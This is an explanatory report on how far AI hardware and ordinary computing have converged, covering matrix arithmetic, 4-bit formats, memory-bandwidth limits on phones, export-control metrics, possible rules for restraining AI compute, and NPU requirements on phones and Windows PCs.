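# Are AI Computing and General-Purpose Computing Merging?

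## What AI calculations need from a chip, and what sparing other computing would mean

General-purpose computing is what an ordinary processor does for whatever program its owner loads, such as an operating system, a browser or a payroll database. AI computing is the narrower work of building and running neural networks, which consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Chip designers have made circuits that do this very fast, and these circuits are now in phones, laptops, gaming cards and server processors as well as in AI data centres. AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task over many steps, also use large numbers of ordinary processors.

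So "AI hardware" and "computers" are no longer obviously two different things. This matters for restraint, meaning any deliberate limit on AI development or the hardware it uses, such as a licence, a cap or a ban. A government might want to limit AI without limiting other computing. Whether it could do so in a few years depends on how far the two have merged, which depends on what AI calculations need from a chip.

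### One multiplication on three kinds of chip

A neural network consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in grids called matrices. Running the network means turning an input into a list of numbers and multiplying that list by one matrix after another.

A toy example uses a matrix with the rows (2, 1) and (3, 4) and the input list (4, 5). Each output number comes from multiplying one row by the list, entry by entry, and adding up the products. The top row gives 2×4 + 1×5 = 13 and the bottom row gives 3×4 + 4×5 = 32, so the output is (13, 32). The chip multiplies each of the four matrix entries, called weights, by an input number and adds the product to a running total. Engineers call that pair of steps a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. With a second input list, (1, 2), the same weights give 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 3×1 + 4×2 = 11. This doubles the arithmetic,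 but the chip has to fetch the weights from memory only once.

A central processing unit, or CPU, has relatively few cores, but each is complex and good at running long sequences of varied instructions in which one step depends on the last. It can easily do the sum above, along with everything else a computer does. But the four products do not depend on one another, so a chip with enough simple circuits could calculate them all at once.

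That is the idea behind the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which began as a way to apply the same simple operation to many pixels. The H100, a data-centre GPU whose speed has become a common yardstick for AI hardware, has 16,896 simple cores for 32-bit numbers, according to NVIDIA (2022). It also has 528 matrix units, which multiply and add whole blocks of numbers at once. By Nvidia's preliminary figures, the chip performs about 120 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers without these units and about 1,000 trillion with them. The H100 is a graphics processor mainly because of its origins, since only two of its 66 clusters of cores can run the programs that draw a picture.

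A neural processing unit, or NPU, is even more specialised than a GPU. It is little more than an array of multiply-accumulate circuits with some memory close by, and it is usually one part of a phone or laptop chip. It cannot run an operating system. Its advantage is that it uses little power. A phone or laptop has roughly one to ten watts available, while a data-centre chip has hundreds, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). GPUs and NPUs are both accelerators, the general word for chips, or parts of chips, that speed up one class of calculation.

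AI data centres still need CPUs. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on technology and security, a single CPU usually sends the heavy arithmetic to four or more AI chips and coordinates them. Moving data between the chips takes time, and the code for it is harder to write than plain CPU code, so CPU designers have started to put matrix units inside the CPU.

### Training and inference

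Training sets the network's weights by feeding it text, measuring how badly it predicted what came next, and adjusting every weight slightly to reduce the error. The training program repeats this over trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Inference is running the finished network to get an output. Both consist largely of the same matrix multiplications, and it is impossible to tell from a single multiplication whether it is part of training or inference.

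Training a model takes far more arithmetic than running it. Inference takes about two operations per weight for each token. Training takes about six for each token in the training data, by the usual rule of thumb, because the program must also work backwards through the network to find how to adjust the weights. Patel and Singh apply this rule to Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, and get about 6.3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion). One H100 working at its full nominal speed would need some 200 years for that. The same chip has enough arithmetic capacity to produce about 7,000 tokens per second from the finished model, if memory could supply data fast enough. Developers of large models therefore gather thousands of chips in one place for training, while much inference can run on any machine with enough memory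 for the weights.

### Why short numbers are good enough

Computers store numbers in bits, and using more bits makes the numbers more precise. A bank's ledger has to be right to the penny, and physics simulations often use 64-bit numbers because small errors compound over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate more rounding error because each output is a sum of thousands of products, and the errors in those products partly cancel.

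Neural networks tolerate surprisingly imprecise numbers. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report from Nvidia, describes a format in which a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Shared multipliers make this coarse scale usable. Every sixteen neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale factor, and the whole matrix shares another. If the largest of the sixteen is 0.12, a factor of 0.02 lets the chip store it as 6. A neighbour of 0.065 becomes 3.25, which the chip rounds to 3 and reads back as 0.06. Errors of this size, about 8 percent, mostly do not harm the network's performance.

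Nvidia's researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with the same model trained at 8 bits. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 percent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model did slightly worse at coding, which the researchers suspect was noise in the test. Despite its name, the 4-bit model used higher precision in places. The researchers kept about 16 percent of the main layers at 16 bits, held other sensitive parts at 16 or 32, and stored a master copy of the weights at 32. When they put all the main layers into 4 bits, training broke down.

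The approach has since worked on a larger model. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the training error stayed within 0.4 percent, on average, of short comparison runs at 16 bits. Inference is easier to compare because one can run the same finished model at both precisions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) does this on thirteen benchmarks, and on twelve the 4-bit score is within two points of the 16-bit score. Both versions score 52.2 percent on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The largest drop, 2.4 points, is on a set of command-line tasks. These results call for some caution, since all three reports concern Nvidia's own models and Nvidia promotes its chips for their 4-bit speed. But phone makers have also adopted 4-bit weights, for their own reasons. Patel and Singh call these weights the practical workhorse of on-device models, which run on the user's own phone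 or PC.

Using half as many bits for each number halves the memory a model takes up and, on the H100, doubles the speed of the matrix units. A climate simulation that needs 64 bits gains little directly from lower precision. Nvidia's preliminary figures for the H100 were 60 trillion operations per second at 64 bits and 2,000 trillion at 8 bits. That gap makes it fairly clear that the chip is meant mainly for AI, and a rule-maker might hope to use such gaps to restrict AI chips while sparing other computing.

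### How fast a device can write for one user

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For every token the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again, because the storage on the chip itself is too small to hold them. And it gets very little work out of each fetch: two operations per weight, as *LazyWeights* (2026) notes. Memory therefore sets the pace. Patel and Singh give the resulting upper limit for a single user:

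**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can read from its memory each second. A model with 3 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, has 1.5 gigabytes of weights. The chip reads all of them to produce each token, so a phone that reads 77 gigabytes per second can write at most about 51 tokens per second (77 ÷ 1.5), which is much faster than people read.

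Generating 51 tokens per second takes about 0.3 trillion operations per second. The NPU in Apple's A18 Pro phone chip is rated at 35 trillion, so it would be busy less than 1 percent of the time. Doubling the NPU's speed would not increase the token rate. Storing the weights at 16 bits would cut the rate to 13 tokens per second.

Memory speed also limits CPUs. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) describes a typical desktop or server CPU as doing about one trillion operations per second while reading about 50 gigabytes per second. The CPU needs 20 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic busy, but 4-bit weights supply only four. At 50 gigabytes per second, the formula gives up to 33 tokens per second for the 3-billion-parameter model on a machine with no AI circuit. For this one job, the specialised circuit therefore hardly affects speed, though it may still save battery. Patel and Singh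 report that much on-device text generation runs on the CPU or GPU, partly because the software for NPUs is less mature.

Real speeds fall short of the formula. With one 8-bit scale factor for every sixteen weights, a 4-bit weight takes up 4.5 bits, which lowers the phone's limit from 51 to about 46 tokens per second. The model also stores data about the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and reads it back for every token. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) therefore adds the size of the cache to that of the weights before dividing by bandwidth. For an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type at 4 bits, the phone's limit is 19 tokens per second at the start of a conversation and about 17 after 4,000 tokens. After 128,000 tokens the cache, stored at 16 bits, would be four times the size of the weights, too large for any phone to hold. Software can also exceed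 the limit by predicting several tokens ahead and having the model check the predictions in one pass.

Data centres get around the memory limit in a different way. In the toy example, once the weights 2, 1, 3 and 4 are on the chip, a second input list needs more arithmetic but no more fetching. So the operator processes many users' requests in each pass through the weights, which engineers call batching. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates the possible speeds for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits on an A100, the H100's predecessor. Memory limits one user to about 145 tokens per second, while the arithmetic would allow more than 10,000. Batching brings the combined output for all users closer to the higher figure. Training also uses batching, since all its text is available in advance, and so does reading a prompt.

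A chip's arithmetic speed matters a great deal for training AI models and serving them to the public, but very little for one person chatting with a small model on a phone.

### Total Processing Performance

The measure of arithmetic speed that US export rules use is Total Processing Performance, or TPP. Its legal definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. In the terms of a chip's datasheet:

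**TPP = TOPS × bit length**

TOPS is trillions of operations per second, and bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. The H100 does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Some policy documents give 15,824, which comes from using 989 instead of 990. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting the speed in a different format. When formats give different results, the highest counts. Nvidia's newer GB300 does 4-bit arithmetic three times as fast as 8-bit, so its 4-bit result would be higher and would set its TPP.

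A laptop NPU rated at 40 TOPS, normally measured at 8 bits, has a TPP of 40 × 8 = 320, which is 2 percent of an H100's. The rule adds together the performance of every processing unit on a chip, so a laptop chip with a CPU, a GPU and an NPU on one piece of silicon scores somewhat higher than its NPU alone.

CPU makers seldom publish a TOPS figure, so CSET calculates one by multiplying the operations each core completes per clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. For example, a hypothetical ten-core desktop chip that runs at 3 gigahertz and completes 32 operations per core per cycle on 32-bit numbers would perform 0.96 trillion operations per second. Its TPP would be about 31, or 0.2 percent of an H100's. The calculation requires choosing between a CPU's base clock speed and its faster boost speed, and at the time of CSET's analysis the rules did not specify which to use.

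TPP is a theoretical peak that leaves out memory bandwidth, which can be the only thing that matters, as the phone example shows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a US rule from January 2026, pairs TPP with a separate bandwidth limit. TPP also leaves out how well chips work together. Fifty laptops have the same TPP as an H100, but they would not perform like one if they were connected over home internet.

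### What a rule could look at

Restraint on AI computing can spare other computing only if a rule can distinguish the two. There are five possible criteria for such a rule.

An official could try to identify AI chips by their design, checking a datasheet for whether the chip has matrix units, which number formats its design favours, or whether its maker sells it for data centres, which is a criterion in the 2023 export rule. This works well as long as only AI chips have these features. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development, does not rely on this approach. Its commentary acknowledges that there is no "bright line" between AI chips and others, and its definition of AI chips includes NPUs and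 even hardware not designed for AI that could be effectively repurposed for it.

Speed is easier to define, and TPP is one definition of it. But a speed limit applies whatever a chip is for, so it covers fast chips for weather forecasting as well as those for chatbots. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary chips each year as they improve.

A rule could apply to clusters rather than single machines, limiting how much computing power somebody can link together. The draft treaty sets this limit at 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. Large training runs need thousands of chips, so a cluster limit can be set far above the computing power of a normal home, though it cannot easily be set above that of a national laboratory.

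A rule based on the program being run would be the most exact, because it could permit a simulation and forbid a training run on the same machine. It would also be the most intrusive, because on-site inspectors or tamper-resistant mechanisms in the hardware would have to monitor the chips continuously and be hard to fool. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, includes the open question of which differences between AI workloads are both meaningful and hard to fake.

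Finally, a rule could regulate the developer and the model instead of the hardware, for instance by requiring a licence for any training run above a certain number of FLOP. Such a rule would spare other computing almost by definition. But the regulator would have to know who is training what, and a developer who wants to hide will not apply for a licence.

Some of these tests take much more work than others. A datasheet shows a chip's design and speed before the chip is sold. Counting the chips in a cluster requires a visit or a reliable register, and checking programs requires access for as long as the chips are running. If AI circuits spread into everything, the easiest tests, those based on design and speed, will fail first.

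### Three senses of merging

"Merging" can mean at least three things, and they have different consequences.

Merging can mean that the same circuits are in every device. A phone, a gaming card and an H100 all contain circuits for multiplying matrices, so a rule based only on whether those circuits are present can't distinguish between them. But devices that share a type of circuit can still be easy to tell apart by other features, as pocket calculators and supercomputers are, even though both contain circuits for addition.

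Merging can mean that the same devices do both jobs. A gaming card may both draw games and run a language model, and a supercomputer may simulate the climate one week and train a model the next. In these cases, the hardware no longer separates AI from other computing. Regulators must then base a rule on the program or the developer, or else set a limit on size and accept that some scientists will have to comply with it.

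Merging can also mean that each kind of hardware can replace the other. This would make sparing other computing impossible, whereas the other two senses only make it awkward. If a developer shut out of AI data centres could train the same model on enough office PCs, a limit on AI chips would achieve little until it covered the PCs as well. Replacement depends heavily on the job. A plain CPU is already a fair substitute for an NPU when one person is chatting with a small model, but for training, by the TPP figures above, it would take about 500 such CPUs to match a single H100, even before counting the difficulty of connecting them. Replacement also need not work in both directions, since no number of NPUs can run a payroll database.

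Barnett and Scher leave open whether other chips could replace AI chips. Their roughly 400 research questions include how likely gaming GPUs, data-centre CPUs and consumer CPUs are to matter to a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI. They also ask what share of the world's computing power these chips make up, and what enforcement would look like if consumer hardware were enough for dangerous AI development. They would like governments to monitor as little hardware as possible, but think the amount that needs monitoring may grow, because each improvement in training methods lets a developer reach the same result with fewer or weaker chips.

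## Phones: neural processors and the models they run

Apple put an AI circuit, the Neural Engine, into its A11 phone chip in 2017, several years before there was much demand for running chatbots on phones. Apple first used it to recognise faces and process pictures. Apple documents very little about it, but Bryngelson (2026) worked out how it operates by measuring two Mac chips and decompiling Apple's software. In *Apple Neural Engine*, he notes that nearly every iPhone and iPad in use today has one.

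### From the A11 to the chips of 2026

Apple rated the A11's Neural Engine at 0.6 trillion operations per second and the A18 Pro's, seven years later, at 35 trillion. Part of that increase may come from counting operations on shorter numbers, so measured speeds are a better guide. In *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, Cai, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a Xiaomi 15, a 2024 flagship with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite chip. Its NPU reached about 16 trillion 8-bit operations per second, its GPU 2.5 trillion and its CPU less than 0.4 trillion. That gives the NPU a TPP of about 130, or 0.8 percent of an H100's.

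Qualcomm made 58 percent of the processors shipped for on-device AI in 2025, according to *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026). Its Taiwanese rival MediaTek also builds NPUs into phone chips, and Meta's software for running small Llama models on phones supports both companies' chips, as Patel and Singh report.

Apple's A20 Pro, announced in September 2026, is the first phone processor made with Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to *Apple's A20 Pro chip puts the iPhone 18 Pro well ahead* (Triggs, 2026). The change in memory may matter more for language models. Before the launch, *A20 Pro Leak Points to 7-Core GPU and 96-Bit Memory Interface* (iClarified, 2026) described leaked diagrams showing a 96-bit memory connection, compared with 64 bits on the A19 Pro. If the leak is right and the memory runs at the same speed, bandwidth would rise by half,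 for example from 77 to about 115 gigabytes per second, and the maximum text-generation speed would rise in proportion.

Google's Tensor G6, the chip in the Pixel 11 phones of August 2026, has an NPU with 50 percent more computing power than the G5's. According to Google's *The Pixel 11 series*, on-device AI tasks run up to 3.5 times as fast. The added computing power can't explain all of that speedup. The NPU also has more memory bandwidth, as Android Authority notes, and the phones run a newer version of Gemini Nano, Google's on-device model.

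### Inside a neural processor

The core of Apple's engine is a grid of multiply-accumulate cells, which multiply 16-bit numbers but keep the running total in a longer format. Bryngelson shows why this matters by adding up 16,000 ones. Apple's engine gets exactly 16,000. A 16-bit total stops growing near 2,000, because beyond 2,048 the format can represent only every second whole number, so each added one is lost to rounding.

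Next to the grid is a small local memory. Bryngelson measured the engine in the M1, a Mac chip, and found that work slows down once the data in use exceeds 2 megabytes. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* describes a version of Hexagon, Qualcomm's NPU, that has 8 megabytes of local memory, a small controller, four programmable vector units (which apply one instruction to a row of numbers) and one matrix unit. Most of the speed comes from the matrix unit, which Cai and colleagues measured at about 8 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 0.33 trillion for the vector units.

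An NPU also differs from a CPU in how it follows a program. Before a network runs for the first time, a compiler turns it into a fixed sequence of steps, such as moving a block of weights in, multiplying it by a block of data and sending the result to a set place. The NPU repeats this sequence on every run. On Apple's engine, results calculated during a run can't change which steps come next. The compiler can handle a loop of ten rounds by writing out all ten, but a loop that continues until the answer is good enough has to return to the CPU for each decision. Handing a job to the NPU also takes time. Bryngelson found that each run of a tiny network on the M1 took about 190 microseconds, of which 98 percent was overhead.

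Developers of phone software also have to fix number ranges in advance. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quant.npu* that phone NPUs work best when the scale for each set of intermediate results is set before the model runs. If a developer allows for values up to 10 and a value of 60 turns up, the NPU cuts it down to 10. If the developer allows for 60 instead, an 8-bit format has steps of almost 0.5, so different small values are rounded to the same number. Language models do produce such outliers, and converting one small model in the obvious way lowered its accuracy by 15.6 percent. Zhang and colleagues' method trains the scales along with the model's other settings. Its accuracy is on average 2.6 percent lower than that of methods that run up to 15 percent slower.

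### Why NPUs read faster than they write

Photo processing suits this design well. A typical step slides a small filter of perhaps nine weights across the whole picture. On a 12-megapixel photo, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 12 million times. For a larger step of this kind on the M1, Bryngelson measured the Neural Engine as 3.8 times as fast as the chip's GPU and nine times as energy-efficient.

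The M1's engine must perform about 141 operations for every byte it fetches from main memory to keep its grid busy. Generating text with 4-bit weights involves four operations per byte. Reading a prompt is much closer to photo processing, because with 500 tokens each fetched weight is used in 500 multiplications, which comes to about 2,000 operations per byte.

Cai and colleagues tested the consequences on four phones with Snapdragon chips from 2023 to 2025. They cooled each phone before the test, switched off its screen and network connection, and had it read 256 tokens and write 256. These are their results for Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, at 4 bits on a OnePlus 15:

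| Part of the chip | Reading the prompt | Energy per token read | Writing the answer | Energy per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 110 tokens/s | 0.041 J | 30.5 tokens/s | 0.21 J |
| GPU | 358 tokens/s | 0.021 J | 25.0 tokens/s | 0.25 J |
| NPU | 815 tokens/s | 0.011 J | 12.2 tokens/s | 0.71 J |

At these speeds, reading a 1,000-token email takes about nine seconds on the CPU and just over one on the NPU. Writing a 400-token reply takes 13 seconds on the CPU and 33 on the NPU. Writing the reply uses 84 joules on the CPU, roughly a tenth of a percent of the energy in a typical phone battery, and more than three times that on the NPU.

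The NPU is slow at generating text partly because its connection to main memory is slower. On the Xiaomi 15, it read 40 gigabytes per second directly from main memory, while the CPU and GPU read 57 to 60. Going through the local memory is faster but hard to program. The NPU also has to follow a fixed sequence of steps, so the compiler reserves room for the longest conversation allowed, and the NPU wastes time doing arithmetic on the empty places.

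Software accounts for a good part of the gap, though. The NPU row comes from Qualcomm's own program, GENIE, and the other two rows come from the popular open-source program llama.cpp. When llama.cpp ran on the NPU, it wrote 19 tokens per second but read only 43, because it left the matrix unit idle. GENIE on the NPU wrote slightly faster than the CPU when the test used a 7-billion-parameter model and shorter intermediate numbers. *Phase Matters* (2026), which studied a model that also takes images, likewise found the NPU 18 percent faster at writing on the Snapdragon 8 Elite. The CPU's lead may therefore not last, but all three parts of the chip share the same main memory, which limits how fast any of them can write.

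*From Data to Device* (2026) ran a 2.7-billion-parameter model, built mainly for German, on phone CPUs with 8-bit weights. On a Snapdragon 8 Elite, the model generated 21 tokens per second, which requires reading about 57 gigabytes of weights per second. That is almost exactly the bandwidth Cai and colleagues measured for the same chip. On a mid-range Snapdragon 7s Gen 3, it generated 4.4 tokens per second, a little slower than most people read.

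### The models Apple and Google put on phones

Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion parameters and was trained to work with 2-bit weights, according to *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025). At 2 bits each, the weights would take up about 0.75 gigabytes. Patel and Singh describe the compression as less uniform, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

In June 2026 Apple announced the model's successors, built in collaboration with Google. AFM 3 Core again has 3 billion parameters. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, which would take 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter and hardly fit in a phone's working memory alongside everything else. Apple therefore keeps the full model in flash storage, where photos and apps are stored, and uses only 1 to 4 billion parameters at a time.

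Data-centre models often use a similar method, choosing a new subset of weights for every token. Flash is too slow for that. If it delivered 3 gigabytes per second and each token needed half a gigabyte of new weights, the phone could write only six tokens per second. AFM 3 Core Advanced instead selects a set of weights when it reads the prompt, loads them into working memory and changes them only occasionally while it writes. Even so, it needs a phone with 12 gigabytes of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. That limits it to the iPhone Air, the 17 Pro and newer top models.

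Apple compared its models with its own earlier software, so the results show progress from one year to the next but can't be used to compare its models with other companies'. Graders preferred AFM 3 Core on 45.6 percent of text prompts and the 2025 model on 23.3 percent, with no preference on the rest. For dictation, they preferred the larger model's output 44.7 percent of the time and the previous system's 17.6 percent.

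Some requests still go to a data centre. Apple's servers generate and edit images and handle complex queries. A model on Nvidia GPUs in Google's cloud handles the hardest work, such as multi-step tasks in which it uses other software.

Google publishes more detail. Gemini Nano 4 comes in a fast version based on the Gemma 4 E2B model and a fuller one based on E4B, as 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports. Google also releases the Gemma models openly. E2B has 5 billion parameters in total, but more than half of them are in lookup tables from which the model needs only one row per token. Google therefore counts it as a model of 2.3 billion. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives these figures for the two phone models and, for comparison, the largest in the family:

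| | E2B | E4B | 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 2.3 billion | 4.5 billion | 31 billion |
| Memory at 16 bits | 4.6 GB | 9.0 GB | 64 GB |
| Memory when compressed | 0.8 GB | 2.3 GB | 19.2 GB |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 60.0 | 69.4 | 85.2 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 37.5 | 42.5 | 89.2 |
| Terminal Bench Hard (command-line tasks) | 3.0 | 8.0 | 36.0 |

The compressed phone models use a mix of 2-bit and 4-bit weights, which average about 2.8 bits in E2B. A conversation of 32,000 tokens adds only 0.05 gigabytes to E2B's memory use and 0.14 gigabytes to E4B's.

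E2B roughly matches Gemma 3 27B, a previous-generation model with over ten times as many parameters. Some of the gain comes from a "thinking mode", in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This is slow on a phone, where 2,000 tokens of reasoning take more than a minute at 30 tokens per second. The phone models are also very weak at command-line tasks, which is consistent with Apple's choice to send multi-step work to its most capable server model.

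### Features and off switches

On iPhones the models rewrite text, summarise notifications and carry out actions inside apps. The larger model also takes dictation and produces more natural voices. On the Pixel 11 the NPU powers Google's Gemini features, live speech translation, the new night photography mode and the 120× zoom of the Pro models, according to Android Central's *Google Tensor G6*.

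Users can turn some of this off. In the 2024 and 2025 versions of the iPhone's operating system, one switch in the settings disabled Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its language and image features. Pixel phones have a separate switch for live translation. Neural networks are also part of how the camera produces ordinary photos, and the iPhone's own camera app has no setting that removes them all. A government that wanted language models off phones could largely do this by having two companies change their software, with no new rule about chips. That would not affect apps that include their own model and run it on the CPU.

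### How many phones can run a language model

Nearly all iPhones and the flagship Android phones of the past several years have some kind of NPU. The worldwide share of phones with one depends on how "NPU" is defined, since cheaper phones often run small neural networks on signal processors that resemble an NPU but lack a matrix unit.

Far fewer phones come with a language model. Gemini Nano was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026). Judging from figures by the market research firm IDC, phone makers shipped about 1.27 billion phones in 2025, so those devices equal about 11 percent of one year's sales. The count excludes iPhones and Android phones that use another company's model. An upper limit is harder to find, but about 42 percent of the phones sold in 2025 cost less than $200, and few of those have enough spare memory for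 a language model. The share of new phones that can run one comfortably is therefore probably above 11 percent and well below 58 percent.

### Memory prices

Memory is getting more expensive, largely because AI data centres are buying so much of it, so that share may not grow every year. IDC's December 2026 forecast has the average phone price rising about 29 percent in 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects a further 16.5 percent rise in 2027, to $682, while shipments fall by 14 percent in 2026 and 12.6 percent in 2027. The drop is steepest for the cheapest phones. IDC expects 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025, according to GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026).

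The shortage affects expensive phones too. Google cut the basic Pixel 11 Pro and Pro XL from 16 gigabytes of memory to 12, and a spokesperson quoted in PhoneArena's *Pixel 11 missed the upgrade everyone was counting on* blamed the shortage. E4B would take up a fifth of those 12 gigabytes. On a phone with 4 gigabytes, it would take up about 60 percent, leaving little for the operating system and apps.

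It is unclear how the memory shortage will affect the number of phones with a language model. If cheap phones disappear faster than expensive ones, the share of new phones that can run a model may rise even while their number falls. Because of the shortage, a limit on AI data centres could help phone buyers by leaving more memory for everyone else.

### A rule covering every chip with an NPU

A rule that covered every chip with an NPU would apply to hundreds of millions of new phones a year and achieve little for the regulator. If phone makers responded by leaving out the NPU, photos and dictation would use more battery. The rule would harm the chatbot less than the camera. The GPU would take over reading prompts, at a bit less than half the NPU's speed in Cai and colleagues' test, but writing answers would be no slower, and in that test it would be faster.

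Makers could also argue about what counts. Qualcomm's NPU without its matrix unit would be a signal processor with vector units, a kind of chip phones had long before language models. Exempting NPUs on the grounds that they only run already trained models wouldn't be quite right, since Bryngelson trained a small network on Apple's Neural Engine.

It would also be hard to check what the circuit is doing. When an iPhone app asks Apple's software to run a network, the software divides the work among the CPU, GPU and NPU, and even the app's developer has no documented way to find out which part did what. Apple's compiler may be a place to check, because it has to translate every network before the NPU can run it. However, Bryngelson bypassed the official route and ran networks on the NPU from an ordinary program, although the compiler was still involved.

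Speed separates phones from data-centre chips far better. The A18 Pro's NPU has a TPP of 280, so a threshold ten times as high would still be less than a fifth of an H100's TPP. About 900 such phones would have to work together to reach the cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents in MIRI's draft treaty.

The margin will shrink. Apple's ratings rose 58-fold in the seven years to 2024, and if they rose that much again, a phone would match today's H100 in rated speed by about 2031. If phones improved by 50 percent a year, as Google's NPU did from the G5 to the G6, that would happen around 2034. Either way, a carefully set speed limit could exempt phones for several years.

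Phone users would still notice limits on AI development, because the models on their phones are trained in data centres. Google trained E2B, the smaller of its two phone models, on 4,096 of its own AI chips, and E4B on 6,144. If a government stopped training runs of that size, existing phones could keep running their current models but would get no new ones like these.

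## Windows PCs: the neural-processor requirement of 2024 and its loosening in 2026

Phone makers added NPUs without telling buyers how fast the NPUs had to be, but in 2024 Microsoft set a minimum NPU speed for PCs and reserved a group of Windows features for machines that met it. In 2026 it began to let other chips run some of those features.

### The requirement of June 2024

Microsoft launched the first Copilot+ PCs on 18 June 2024, according to TechSpot. Microsoft's *NPU paves the way toward a more intelligent Windows* (2025) explains that a PC needed an NPU capable of at least 40 TOPS to qualify. The PC also needed 16 gigabytes of memory and solid-state storage. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, despite its similar name, needs none of this hardware and works over the internet on any Windows 11 PC, according to Digital Trends.

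Pavan Davuluri, who runs Windows at Microsoft, said in an interview the year after the launch that the aim was to put fast AI computing on the device without using much energy (The Rundown AI, *Microsoft's hybrid AI vision*). That suited the main feature, Recall, which takes a picture of the screen every few seconds so that the user can later find something by describing it. Processing the screen all day on the graphics chip would drain a laptop's battery. On a PC with 256 gigabytes of storage, Recall gets 25 gigabytes, enough for about three months of pictures, according to *Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft's page for business customers.

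Other features also ran on the NPU. Click to Do suggests actions for text or images on the screen, Live Captions translates speech from more than 40 languages into English, and Windows Studio Effects keeps a speaker centred during a video call. Some of these improved on features that every Windows 11 PC already had, such as captions without translation and background blur in video calls.

Even before the 2026 change, language models could run on a Windows PC without an NPU. Microsoft directed developers who wanted to run a model on any Windows PC to Foundry Local, a tool that used the CPU or GPU. Only the AI functions built into Windows, which an app could call without supplying its own model, required a Copilot+ PC. Microsoft's *Why the NPU changes how PCs run AI* describes a demonstration in which a CPU, a GPU and an NPU each counted faces in a live video, with different speed, energy use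 and heat. The 40-TOPS threshold was therefore a choice about which PCs would get good performance at low power, since other PCs could do the same calculations.

### The same model on a graphics card

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft announced it was opening some of the built-in functions to other chips. According to Microsoft's *Build 2026* (2026), the language model in Windows would run on capable graphics cards, while speech recognition and a function that sharpens blurry video would run on CPUs. The language model needs at least an Nvidia GeForce RTX 30 card with 6 gigabytes of its own memory, according to TechSpot. Nvidia began selling that series in 2020, so some gaming PCs nearly four years older than the first Copilot+ PC now qualify.

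At first this was only for developers, who needed a test version of Windows with the Developer Mode setting turned on and a recent Nvidia driver. Support for AMD cards was to follow.

Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* compares running the Phi Silica model on an NPU and on a GPU. The weights and the quality of the answers are the same on both chips. The NPU version has two software advantages that the GPU version lacks: it uses a small draft model to predict tokens ahead, and it can compress long prompts. The GPU version also uses more power, competes with games and video for the same chip, and has to fit into the card's memory.

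Microsoft says the GPU version responds more slowly but gives no timings, and this may not be true on every PC. Many RTX 30 cards read memory at more than 300 gigabytes per second, over twice the rate of a typical thin laptop. Since memory speed limits how fast a model can generate text, a desktop card may well be faster than a laptop's NPU, even without the draft model. The power difference is harder to remove with a software update.

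By mid-2026 the functions were divided among the chips like this:

| Function in Windows | NPU | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi Silica (summaries, rewriting, answers) | Yes | Some Nvidia cards, in testing | No |
| Video sharpening | Yes | No | Yes |
| Speech recognition for apps | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall and Click to Do | Yes | No | No |
| Translated captions and improved search | Yes | No | No |

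So most of the features that users see still needed an NPU. The table also shows that video sharpening runs on an NPU or a CPU but not on a GPU, even though GPUs were originally designed for graphics. This suggests that which chips can run a feature depends largely on which versions Microsoft has written and tested.

### An AI function that belongs to Windows

The chip matters less because of how apps use these functions. An app first checks whether a function is available in Windows. According to Microsoft's guidance for developers, the result can be that the model is ready, that Windows needs to download it, or that the PC can't run it. If the PC can't run it, the app may hide the feature or send the work to a data centre.

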